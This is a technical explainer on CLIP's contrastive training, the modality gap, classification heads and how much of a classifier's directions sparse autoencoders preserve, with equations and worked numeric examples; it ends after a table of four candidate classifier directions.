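# The Geometry of CLIP Representations and What Sparse Autoencoders Recover of Classifier Directions

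## Contrastive models, classification heads and sparse autoencoders

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a family of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns images and text into vectors with the same number of dimensions, so that the vectors for an image and a matching caption point in similar directions. This makes it possible to classify images without training on labelled ones, by choosing the class name whose vector is closest to the image's. The vectors are hard to interpret because each is a list of several hundred numbers, and a single number may not mean anything on its own. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) come from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks. An SAE approximates a vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, and researchers hope that people can recognise what each of these represents. The approximation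 leaves out part of the original vector, and that part may matter to a classifier.

### CLIP and its training loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder is either a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is also a transformer. Each encoder ends in a linear projection into a shared space of $d$ dimensions ($d$ = 512 for the smaller vision transformers, 768 for the largest, ViT-L/14), and the model then rescales the result to length 1 to produce the embedding. If $x_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ is the embedding of its caption, their dot product $x_i \cdot y_i$ equals their cosine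 similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, because both have length 1. The cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training works on batches of $N$ pairs and uses a contrastive loss, which raises the similarity of matched pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, write CLIP's version as

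$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image $i$ from all $N$ captions in the batch. The second is the probability of choosing the right image for caption $i$, which makes the loss symmetric. The scale $t$ is the inverse of a temperature, and the model learns it along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started the temperature at 0.07, so $t$ began near 14.3, and they capped $t$ at 100 because training became unstable above that. Their batches held 32,768 pairs.

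Three pairs are enough to see the loss at work. Suppose the encoders currently give these cosine similarities (invented numbers):

| | "a dog on grass" | "a cat on a sofa" | "a red car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog photo | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| cat photo | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| car photo | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

At the starting temperature, the dog photo gets its own caption with probability 0.65, the cat caption with 0.32 and the car caption with 0.04, so its row contributes −log 0.65, or about 0.44, to the loss. The cat and car rows contribute 0.36 and 0.15, and the three columns contribute 0.40, 0.39 and 0.16. The average of the six is 0.32, compared with 1.10 for a model that assigns equal probability to every pairing. Raising $t$ to 100 with the same similarities reduces the loss to about 0.002, because a cosine gap of 0.05 becomes a gap of 5 in the exponent. Each mismatched pair enters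 the loss through both its row and its column, and the gradient with respect to its similarity is proportional to the sum of the two probabilities it receives there. That sum is about 0.60 for the dog photo with the cat caption and 0.10 for the dog photo with the car caption, so training pushes the dog photo away from the cat caption about six times as strongly as from the car caption.

The contrastive loss depends only on differences between image-text similarities, so adding 0.5 to every similarity would not change it. The loss therefore does not require matched pairs to have a cosine similarity close to 1. In trained models, image and text embeddings occupy separate regions, which is known as the modality gap.

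SigLIP, introduced by Zhai and colleagues, replaces CLIP's softmax over the batch with a sigmoid, so the loss treats each of the $N^2$ image-text pairings as a separate binary classification. It also adds a learned bias to the scaled similarity. Experiments on sparse autoencoders often use SigLIP models alongside CLIP.

### Classification heads

A classification head is a linear map from an embedding to one score, or logit, per class. For $K$ classes,

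$$\ell = Wx + b, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\ell_{c'}}}$$

where row $w_c$ of the matrix $W$ belongs to class $c$, and the softmax on the right turns logits into probabilities. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A choice between classes $a$ and $c$ depends on the embedding only through $(w_a - w_c)\cdot x$, which is why adding one and the same vector to every row of $W$ changes no probability.

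In a zero-shot head, the rows come from CLIP's text encoder. Each class name is put into a prompt such as "a photo of a dog", and the prompt's embedding, a unit vector, is multiplied by the scale $t$ and used as $w_c$, with no bias. The dog row in the table above is a small example, with three captions as the classes. Radford and colleagues describe training in the same way, with every batch as a classification task that has 32,768 classes and one example of each. The wording of the prompt matters, in part because class names can be ambiguous. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, includes both the bird and the machine called "crane". Using "A photo of a {label}." instead of the bare name raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text embeddings of 80 different prompts per class added another 3.5. Since different prompts give different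 rows, the same set of classes has many possible zero-shot heads.

The other common head is the linear probe, which keeps the encoder fixed and fits $W$ and $b$ by logistic regression on labelled images. On ImageNet, the best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% with its zero-shot head and 85.4% with a linear probe. Labels may not explain all of this difference, because the two heads received different vectors. For the vision transformers, the probe took the image encoder's output before the projection into the shared space. In ViT-L/14, that vector has 1,024 dimensions and the embedding has 768, so the projection must discard at least 256 directions that the probe could use and the zero-shot head could not. The probe's advantage did not carry over to ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes in drawings and other renditions. There, the same probe scored 4.7 points lower than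 the zero-shot head.

### Superposition and the overcomplete dictionary

An embedding with $d$ coordinates may represent more than $d$ features. If it does, neither the coordinates nor any rotation of them can give each feature its own axis, which limits what we can learn by interpreting the axes one at a time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

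This is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. The directions can't all be at right angles, so the features interfere with each other. In the pentagon, a feature active at strength 1 also produces a reading of cos 72°, about 0.31, along each neighbouring direction. A network can tolerate or filter out these false readings as long as few features are active together. Higher dimensions allow many more features for the same level of interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

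Undoing superposition requires an overcomplete dictionary, which is a list of more than $d$ candidate directions, and a rule that only a few of them may be used at once. Without this rule there is no unique solution. For example, infinitely many combinations of five vectors in the plane add up to the same point. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about how far their toy networks generalise to real ones, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. For CLIP, superposition is a working assumption of the method.

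### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE learns the dictionary and the rule for using it together. In the form that *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) gives for embeddings from a frozen vision model, with the symbols adapted,

$$h = E(x - b_D) + b_E, \qquad z = \sigma(h), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b_D = b_D + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j a_j$$

The encoder matrix $E$ produces $m$ numbers, with $m$ much larger than $d$. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, which leaves the sparse code $z$. The decoder adds up the columns $a_j$ of $D$, each weighted by $z_j$. These columns are called atoms, and together they form the dictionary. Each coordinate $z_j$ is called a latent. Training minimises the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ over a large set of embeddings, without using class labels or a classification head.

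SAEs differ mainly in how $\sigma$ and the loss produce the zeros. The older method uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds an L1 penalty $\lambda\sum_j z_j$ to the loss. The penalty also makes the nonzero latents too small, which *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes as shrinkage. For example, if an embedding is exactly $s$ times one unit-length atom, the best code minimises $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which gives $z = s - \lambda/2$ instead of $s$, even though the SAE has found the right atom. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) points out that doubling an atom's length and halving its latent reduces the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Fixing every atom's length at 1 prevents this.

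TopK removes the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest latents of each input and sets the rest to zero, a rule from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013). Gao and colleagues applied it to language models, where it reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity. Its weakness is that a plain picture gets as many latents as a crowded one. BatchTopK relaxes this by keeping the $n \times k$ largest latents across a batch of $n$ inputs. Suppose $k = 2$ and two images have latents (0.9, 0.1, 0.05) and (0.6, 0.5, 0.4). TopK keeps two from each, including the 0.1. BatchTopK keeps one from the first image and three from the second. On activations of the language model GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues found that it used from one to more than 80 latents per input. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from many batches replaces the batch-wide selection, so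 the code for one input does not depend on what else is in the batch (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares these rules on embeddings from CLIP, two generations of SigLIP, and AIMv2. BatchTopK performed slightly better than the other SAEs.

Such comparisons rest on two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

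$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean embedding. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 1. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, report 0.22 for a TopK SAE on CLIP's image representations, and 1.28 when they applied the same dictionary to the model after further training had moved those representations. The denominator deserves attention. For unit-length embeddings the variance equals $1 - \|\bar{x}\|^2$, so if the mean had length 0.7, a squared error of 0.10 per embedding would be an FVU of about 0.20, twice what division by the squared length would suggest. Definitions vary a little too. The formula in *ClasSAE* (2026), for CLIP embeddings of ImageNet, takes the variance of the error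 in the numerator, and so ignores any constant offset between embeddings and reconstructions.

Cosine similarity between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ is a third measure. It does not depend on the length of either vector. Length also does not affect which class a zero-shot head picks, but the class probabilities change if a shortened reconstruction goes into the head without rescaling.

These figures don't guarantee that a dictionary has captured any structure in the data. Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an SAE with unlimited atoms and one active latent, which could reconstruct perfectly by storing every possible vector.

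### Where the autoencoder sits

A vision transformer carries one vector per image patch through its layers, plus an extra vector, the class token, which gathers information about the whole image. In CLIP's vision transformers, the final class token is normalised and projected to produce the embedding. An SAE can be trained on any of these vectors. The first SAEs for CLIP, in 2024, used the class token in a late layer. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) released SAEs for every layer of a base-size CLIP model, with separate versions for the class token, the patches and all tokens together. Each has 49,152 latents for 768 dimensions. *Prisma* reports that patch vectors needed 500 or more active latents, far above the 12 to 74 it cites for GPT-2 Small. Papadimitriou and colleagues used the final embedding.

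For classification the last position is special. Put the reconstruction into the zero-shot head and the logit of class $c$ becomes, up to the common scale,

$$w_c \cdot \hat{x} = w_c \cdot b_D + \sum_j z_j\,(w_c \cdot a_j)$$

When an SAE is trained on the embedding that the head reads, each atom adds to each class score in proportion to its activation, and the dot product of the atom's decoder direction and the class's weight vector gives the amount added per unit of activation. This formula doesn't hold for an SAE at an earlier layer, because a change to the class token there passes through attention, nonlinear layers and normalisation before it reaches the head, and a change to a patch token must first reach the class token. Even an SAE on the final class token is separated from the zero-shot head by the projection. Results from these positions are evidence about CLIP, but they do not directly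 measure what a dictionary preserves of the information the head uses.

An SAE and a classification head both use linear directions in the final embedding, but for different purposes. If an SAE fails to represent a direction $u$ and returns the average there, its loss rises by the variance of $u \cdot x$, whether that variance comes from lighting, background, or the difference between two breeds of dog. For the head, the rows of its weight matrix determine how much each direction matters. With ten classes in 512 dimensions, at most nine independent directions affect the probabilities. ImageNet's 1,000 classes impose no such limit, but the head can still depend far more on some directions than on others. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), which uses a TopK SAE to adjust CLIP embeddings, asks whether reconstruction alone can "reliably capture features that are most useful for classification".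 That depends on whether the embeddings vary a great deal along the directions the head uses.

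## How contrastive training arranges images and captions

How far embeddings vary along a given direction depends on training. CLIP's training uses no class labels, so whatever the embeddings contain about dogs and cats comes from matching images with captions. One line of theory describes how this matching spreads embeddings over the unit sphere, and another describes which properties of an image determine where its embedding lies.

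### Alignment and uniformity

The term that one image contributes to the contrastive loss has two parts:

$$-\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}} = -t\,x_i\cdot y_i + \log\sum_j e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}$$

The first part falls as the image moves towards its own caption. The second falls as the image moves away from the captions in the batch, and the closest captions dominate the sum because of the exponential. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, named these tendencies alignment and uniformity. They studied a simpler case with a single encoder, where a matched pair consists of two randomly altered copies of one image and $M$ other images serve as mismatches. They proved that, as $M$ grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

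$$-t\,\mathbb{E}\left[x\cdot x^{+}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{t\,x\cdot x^{-}}\right]$$

where $x$ and $x^+$ are the embeddings of two copies of an image and $x^-$ is the embedding of an unrelated one. The first term is smallest exactly when both copies always have the same embedding. The second is smallest when the embeddings cover the unit sphere evenly, provided that some encoder can achieve this. On a finite set of images no encoder can do both perfectly, since perfect alignment reduces $N$ images to at most $N$ points.

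A mean of zero does not guarantee uniformity, because half the embeddings could be at one point and half at the opposite point. Wang and Isola instead measured uniformity as the logarithm of the average of $e^{-k\|x-x'\|^2}$ over pairs of embeddings, with $k$ a positive constant. At $k = 2$, the two-point arrangement scores about −0.7. An even spread in 512 dimensions scores about −4, because random directions there are almost perpendicular.

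CLIP's loss compares images only with captions. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe, 2024) points out that no term in the loss pushes images away from each other, so two photographs move apart only because they have to match different captions. Even so, *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) proves that, with unlimited data and encoders that can produce any arrangement, the loss reaches its minimum only when every image coincides with its caption and the embeddings cover the sphere evenly, neither of which happens in trained CLIP models.

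### Which features the embedding keeps

For a simplified model, Nakada, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Multimodal Contrastive Learning and Incorporating Unpaired Data*, worked out which features of an image survive in its embedding. Let $u_i$ be a list of features of image $i$, and $v_i$ a list of features of its caption. Two matrices turn these into embeddings, $x_i = G_I u_i$ and $y_i = G_T v_i$, without rescaling to length 1. Up to a constant factor, the gradient of the contrastive loss is then the gradient of $-\mathrm{tr}(G_I S G_T^\top)$, with the matrix

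$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \beta_i\, u_i v_i^\top - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\neq j}\beta_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top$$

held constant. Here $\beta_{ij}$ is the mismatched pair's average probability across its row and column, as in the three-pair example above. The weight $\beta_i$ is the average probability that image $i$ and its caption lose to wrong partners, which is 0.34 for the dog photo in that example. A gradient step therefore strengthens the link between features that occur together in matched pairs, and weakens it for features that occur together in the mismatches that the model still confuses.

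These weights change after every step, so $S$ changes too. Nakada and colleagues obtain a fixed matrix by dropping the logarithm and the exponential from the loss, which leaves

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_i (u_i-\bar u)(v_i-\bar v)^\top$$

This is the cross-covariance of image and caption features. Each entry gives the covariance of one image feature with one caption feature across matched pairs. The simplified loss could fall without limit if the matrices kept growing, so Nakada and colleagues add a penalty $\frac{\rho}{2}\|G_I^\top G_T\|_F^2$ on the squared entries of the product. The best solution is then

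$$G_I^\top G_T = \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_{k=1}^{d} s_k\, p_k q_k^\top$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the leading singular vectors of $S$, and $s_k$ are its singular values. The vectors $p_1$ and $q_1$ are the unit-length combinations of image features and caption features that have the largest covariance, and $s_1$ is that covariance. Each later pair has the largest covariance among combinations perpendicular to the earlier ones. With $d$ dimensions, the embedding keeps the $d$ combinations that images and captions share most strongly.

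Suppose that photos of dogs vary in three independent features (invented numbers). Breed is +1 or −1, and every caption states it. Coat colour is also +1 or −1, but only one caption in ten mentions it, and the others have a 0 in that place. Lighting has variance 9 and never appears in a caption. If $\rho = 1$ and the two encoders share the scale equally, the result is:

| Feature | Variance in the images | Covariance with captions | Variance in the embeddings |
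|---|---|---|---|
| Breed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coat colour | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lighting | 9 | 0 | 0 |

An autoencoder with few dimensions, trained on the image features, would preserve lighting before any other feature, but the contrastive encoder discards it. The contrastive encoder keeps coat colour, which a linear probe could still recover exactly, though it makes up only 9% of the embeddings' variance.

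Contrastive training does little to preserve visual features that don't covary with the captions, but the captions don't have to mention a feature for the embedding to encode it. If dark photos tend to have captions with the word "night", the embedding encodes lighting. It can also encode the grass in pictures of cows, even if no caption mentions grass, because grass helps to predict the word "cow".

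Nakada and colleagues also modeled the inputs as a shared signal plus noise that is independent between image and caption. If the signal is not too weak relative to the noise, the error in the recovered signal directions shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, even when a fixed fraction of the pairs are wrong. By contrast, they cite earlier work showing that an autoencoder's error can stay constant as data grows if the noise is much stronger in some features than in others.

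Unlike this model, CLIP uses deep networks as encoders, rescales embeddings to length 1, and has no such penalty in its loss. Nakada and colleagues extend the gradient result to matrices whose entries depend smoothly on other parameters, but these matrices still act linearly on the input. The account fits CLIP best at the final projection, which is linear, if we treat the layers below as fixed and ignore the rescaling. Even there, with the full contrastive loss, it describes the direction of each training step, not where training ends.

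A related result does without linear encoders, although it covers images only. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, define a graph whose points are all the altered copies of all images. Two copies have a link if they can come from the same original. Two very different French bulldogs may then be connected through a chain of intermediate pictures, while links between dogs and cats are rare. HaoChen and colleagues replace the usual loss with

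$$-2\,\mathbb{E}\left[x\cdot x^{+}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(x\cdot x^{-})^2\right]$$

and prove that its minimiser recovers, up to a linear transformation, the leading eigenvectors of the graph's normalised adjacency matrix. These eigenvectors separate the graph into its weakly connected parts. If few links cross between classes and the embedding has more dimensions than the graph has separate clusters, a linear probe on the embedding has a small error.

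In both accounts, the training pairs determine what information counts as shared. For HaoChen and colleagues, it is whatever remains after cropping and colour changes, and for CLIP it would be whatever remains when the image is described in a caption. However, a guarantee of low probe error does not establish how much variance a direction has, because a probe can enlarge a weak direction by giving it a large weight, as with coat colour in the table.

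Evidence from trained models supports a loose version of this consequence but not a strict one. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) confirms that contrastive image-text models favour objects over other properties, and relates this bias to what captions tend to mention. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) finds that explaining how the two sets of embeddings differ requires allowing for information specific to images or to text, so some variation without a counterpart in the other modality remains in the embeddings.

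### The modality gap

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the modality gap as the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i$$

For CLIP embeddings of 5,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, $g$ has length 0.82. Two points on the unit sphere can be at most 2 apart.

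Liang and colleagues traced the gap partly to the untrained encoders. A deep network with random weights sends all its inputs into a narrow cone. In a randomly initialised ResNet, a type of convolutional network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings is 0.99. The nonlinear layers cause this, since networks without them show little of the effect. Different random weights give different cones, so the image and caption embeddings start out apart.

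Training does not close the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings. At CLIP's learned temperature of 0.01, the contrastive loss was lowest at the original distance and rose when Liang and colleagues moved the two sets of embeddings towards each other and rescaled them to length 1. This increase gradually disappeared at higher temperatures. They also trained small models from scratch on COCO at temperature 0.01. The gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 with ordinary initialisation, and from 0.04 to 0.75 when they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings. The initial separation between the cones therefore affects the final size of the gap, but the loss opened a large gap even when there was almost none at the start.

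Others had suggested mismatched pairs or insufficient training as causes of the gap. Fahim and colleagues tested a case that excludes both, along with the cones. They moved one image encoder's embeddings onto another's, then trained the two encoders on pairs of identical photographs until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier's accuracy at identifying which encoder an embedding came from rose from 50% to 100%, but the distance between the means rose only from 0.00 to 0.06. (If this distance is squared, as in the paper's formula, it corresponds to about 0.24 on Liang and colleagues' scale.) The contrastive loss can therefore make two sets of embeddings separable in ideal conditions, but this experiment did not reproduce a gap of CLIP's size.

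Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, did produce a large one. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on differently altered copies of handwritten digits. The size of the gap depended on the temperature:

| Experiment | Matched pairs | Distance between means |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, temperature 0.01 | photo and caption | 1.19 → 1.30 |
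| Liang and colleagues, temperature 0.01, initial gap removed | photo and caption | 0.04 → 0.75 |
| Fahim and colleagues, initial gap removed | two identical photos | 0.00 → 0.06 |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.01, identical starting weights | two altered copies of a digit | 0.75 after training |
| Mager and colleagues, temperature 0.09, identical starting weights | two altered copies of a digit | 0.07 after training |

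Mager and colleagues explain this by assuming that the encoders cannot match every pair correctly. If a wrong caption scores higher than the right one, then at low temperature the image adds about $t(\max_j x_i\cdot y_j - x_i\cdot y_i)$ to the loss. With $t = 100$, a shortfall of 0.10 adds 10. Shrinking all differences between similarities to a fifth of their size reduces this to 2 without changing the ranking. The loss on correctly matched pairs rises only slightly as long as their margins remain large compared with $1/t$. When an image's similarities to the captions fall within a narrow range, all the captions lie at about the same angle from it, as they would in a separate cluster.

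We can calculate what a gap costs. Start with embeddings that have no gap, multiply them by $\alpha$, and add one new coordinate that equals $\beta$ for every image and $-\beta$ for every caption. If $\alpha^2+\beta^2 = 1$, the length is still 1, and the similarities become

$$x_i'\cdot y_j' = \alpha^2\, x_i\cdot y_j - \beta^2$$

The constant $\beta^2$ cancels in the softmax, so the loss changes only because $\alpha^2 t$ replaces $t$. A gap of 0.82 requires $\beta = 0.41$ and gives $\alpha^2 = 0.83$, which is equivalent to lowering $t$ from 100 to 83. This barely raises the loss for a model that matches every pair well, and it can reduce the loss for a model that makes confident mistakes and cannot adjust $t$.

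This calculation also suggests how captions could contribute to the gap. *Two Effects, One Trigger* attributes the gap to information imbalance, meaning that captions describe only part of what their images contain. A caption like "a dog on grass" fits thousands of photos, so no encoder can reliably match it to one of them, and a less confident model does better. The paper describes the gap as a symptom of embedding changes that make the logits less confident. Fahim and colleagues found separation even with identical photos, so imbalance is not necessary for separation, though it may still affect the size of the gap. The large gaps in the table all come from pairs whose members differ, but the experiments also differ in their data and encoders.

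### What the recent theory assumes

Yi and colleagues conclude that the contrastive loss tends to close the gap, which seems to contradict Mager and colleagues. They model each modality as a cloud around a centre on the sphere (a von Mises-Fisher distribution) and let the batch size go to infinity. The gap is then zero at the minimum of the loss. It is still zero if each cloud must remain a cone of fixed width, although this proof considers only the loss of the pair at the two centres. If the image and text embeddings lie in different hyperplanes, the gap persists and approaches the smallest possible angle between them. Yi and colleagues attribute the gap to dimension collapse, the failure of embeddings to use all the available dimensions, which they observe in CLIP's embeddings of COCO.

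Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. In the cases where Yi and colleagues find no gap, an image can coincide with its caption, while Mager and colleagues assume that some error is unavoidable. Assuming unavoidable error is more realistic for captions that fit many images. The hyperplane theorem assumes collapse, so it does not explain why the two encoders collapse differently.

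Other work studies the course of training rather than the minimum of the loss. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that initialisation and the dynamics of the contrastive loss together leave a gap. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), which trains a Vietnamese image-text model, summarises an earlier analysis that links the gap to mismatched pairs and the learnable temperature. These results can be true even if the gap vanishes at an ideal minimum that training never reaches.

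### How a shared offset changes class scores

Suppose that every image embedding moves by the same vector $g$. The logit of class $c$ becomes

$$w_c\cdot(x+g) + b_c = (w_c\cdot x + b_c) + w_c\cdot g$$

The added amount depends on the class but not on the image. The difference between the logits of classes $a$ and $c$ changes by $(w_a - w_c)\cdot g$. The ranking of the classes stays the same for every possible embedding only if $g$ is orthogonal to every difference between class weights. Otherwise, the shift can change the predicted class for images close enough to a decision boundary.

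Subtracting the gap from the images is an example of this. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) shows that in zero-shot classification, this subtraction is exactly equivalent to adding a bias to each class. The paper also finds that one direction accounts for 94.4–99.9% of the squared length of the separation between the means across CLIP and SigLIP encoders, so a single vector approximates the gap well.

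In a zero-shot head, $w_c = t\,y_c$, and the large $t$ magnifies small differences between prompts. Suppose $t = 100$, $y_{\text{dog}}\cdot g = -0.33$ and $y_{\text{cat}}\cdot g = -0.35$ (invented values). Subtracting $g$ then raises the dog logit by 33 and the cat logit by 35. This relative gain of 2 for cat is enough to turn probabilities of 88% dog and 12% cat into a tie. Since $y_c\cdot g$ is the prompt's average similarity to images minus its average similarity to texts, subtracting $g$ favours the classes whose prompts' similarity to texts most exceeds their similarity to images. These are not necessarily the classes the model had underrated.

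Adding the same vector to every class prompt embedding (each row of $W$) changes all of an image's class scores by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if we then rescale the prompt embeddings to length 1, because their lengths differ after the shift. Rescaling the image embeddings changes only the classifier's confidence.

The measured effects of shifting are small or inconsistent, as one would expect from a bias unrelated to the task. Liang and colleagues moved and rescaled both modalities, then reported accuracy at the best gap size for each dataset, so their figures could hardly have shown a loss. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.8% with a larger gap on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and from 54.1% to 56.5% with a smaller gap on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* likewise found that moving the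 text embeddings had inconsistent effects, but argues for closing the gap to improve robustness.

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* reviews earlier attempts to shift the means together or project out a few directions. With one exception, these attempts worsened cross-modal performance. The paper finds that the difference in means explains most of the gap but not the whole mismatch between the two distributions, so a shift cannot make them coincide. Yi and colleagues add that shifting and then rescaling the embeddings changes their distribution arbitrarily, which can worsen the alignment of individual pairs.

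Closing the gap through further training changes more than an offset. Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with several losses and tested zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet:

| Fine-tuning loss | Gap | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, learned temperature starting at 0.01 | 0.88 | 51.9% |
| Contrastive, high temperature (0.70) | 0.02 | 15.5% |
| Mixed negatives, 1% | 0.12 | 54.0% |
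| Mixed negatives, 50% | 0.05 | 46.3% |

The mixed-negative loss swaps the image and text embeddings of some pairs in each batch, so that images also have to differ from other images. A little mixing removed most of the gap and improved accuracy, while more mixing narrowed the gap further but reduced accuracy. The high temperature ruined zero-shot classification, yet it gave the best results for linear probes that detected objects in COCO images, with an average precision of 70, compared with 18 for the ordinary loss. The image embeddings still contained the class information, but text prompts no longer picked it out well.

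Fahim and colleagues reported better zero-shot classification after adding alignment and uniformity terms to CLIP's loss, but a version of that loss reached only 43.6% on ImageNet in Mager and colleagues' comparison. Fahim and colleagues also replaced CLIP's final projection with a smaller one of 32 to 128 dimensions, which may explain part of the difference.

The size of the gap between image and caption embeddings is a poor predictor of accuracy. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder grows, but zero-shot performance does not improve steadily. The analysis that *ViCLIP-OT* summarises found that zero-shot and linear-probe accuracy depend more on uniformity than on the gap.

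An SAE trained only on images can represent a constant offset with its bias $b_D$. If its reconstructions still share a constant error $e$, the score of class $c$ shifts by $w_c\cdot e$, but an FVU computed from the variance of the error is unaffected. When one SAE is trained on both images and captions, the gap $g$ between their means adds to the variance of the data. In an equal mixture it adds $\|g\|^2/4$, or about 0.17 for CLIP's gap of 0.82, while the total variance of unit-length embeddings is at most 1. An SAE can therefore reduce its loss by using atoms to mark the modality, and SAEs trained on such mixtures contain latents that fire only for images or only for text.

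## What counts as a classifier direction

A direction is a classifier direction if moving an embedding along it changes the difference between class scores. Which directions qualify depends on the classifier head, so text prompts and a trained probe can have different classifier directions for the same two classes.

### Softmax and the centred head

Adding the same vector to every row of $W$ changes no probability, so only the differences between rows matter. Subtracting the mean row from every row removes this shared offset and leaves the centred head $\tilde W$. A step along a unit vector $u$ changes the logit of class $c$ by $w_c\cdot u$. The probabilities stay the same exactly when this change is equal for all classes, that is, when $\tilde W u = 0$.

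Centring can reverse which directions seem to matter. Suppose $W$ has three class rows, (10, 1), (10, 0) and (10, −1). Its singular values are 17.3 along the first axis and 1.4 along the second, so the first axis looks far more important. After centring, the rows are (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), and the first axis has no effect. The rows of a zero-shot head also share a large common component, because text embeddings occupy one region of the sphere and the prompts share most of their wording.

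For a head with few classes, it is informative that a direction lies in the span of the centred rows. With 1,000 classes and 512 or 768 dimensions, the rows can span the whole space. Every direction then changes some score difference, and the logits discard nothing, as Shin and Kim (2026) note in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* for an ImageNet classifier with 768 features. For such a head we have to ask how much a direction matters. The mean squared change in score difference, over all pairs of classes, is

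$$\frac{2}{K-1}\,\|\tilde W u\|^2$$

The singular values of $\tilde W$ give $\|\tilde W u\|$ for a set of perpendicular directions $u$, ordered from the most influential to the least. If the largest is 20 and the smallest is 0.2, an error along the first direction changes the score differences 100 times as much as an error of the same length along the last.

The effect on the probabilities also depends on the image. For a small step $\varepsilon$ along $u$, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is about $\varepsilon^2/2$ times the variance of $w_c\cdot u$ across classes, with each class weighted by its current probability. If the head gives a photo 50% husky and 50% malamute, this variance depends only on how much the rows for those two classes differ along $u$. A direction that separates boats from trucks but not the two breeds has almost no effect on that photo's probabilities.

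### Four candidate directions

For two classes $a$ and $c$, at least four vectors could be called the classifier direction. Let $\Delta\mu = \mu_a - \mu_c$ be the difference between their mean embeddings, and let $\Sigma_w$ be the within-class covariance, which describes how embeddings scatter around their own class mean.

| Candidate | Formula | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of class means | $\Delta\mu$ | labelled images |
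| Linear discriminant | $\Sigma_w^{-1}\Delta\mu$ | labelled images, including their scatter |
| Trained probe | $w_a - w_c$ after fitting | labelled images and the regularisation |
| Text direction | $t\,(y_a - y_c)$ | the prompts and the text encoder |

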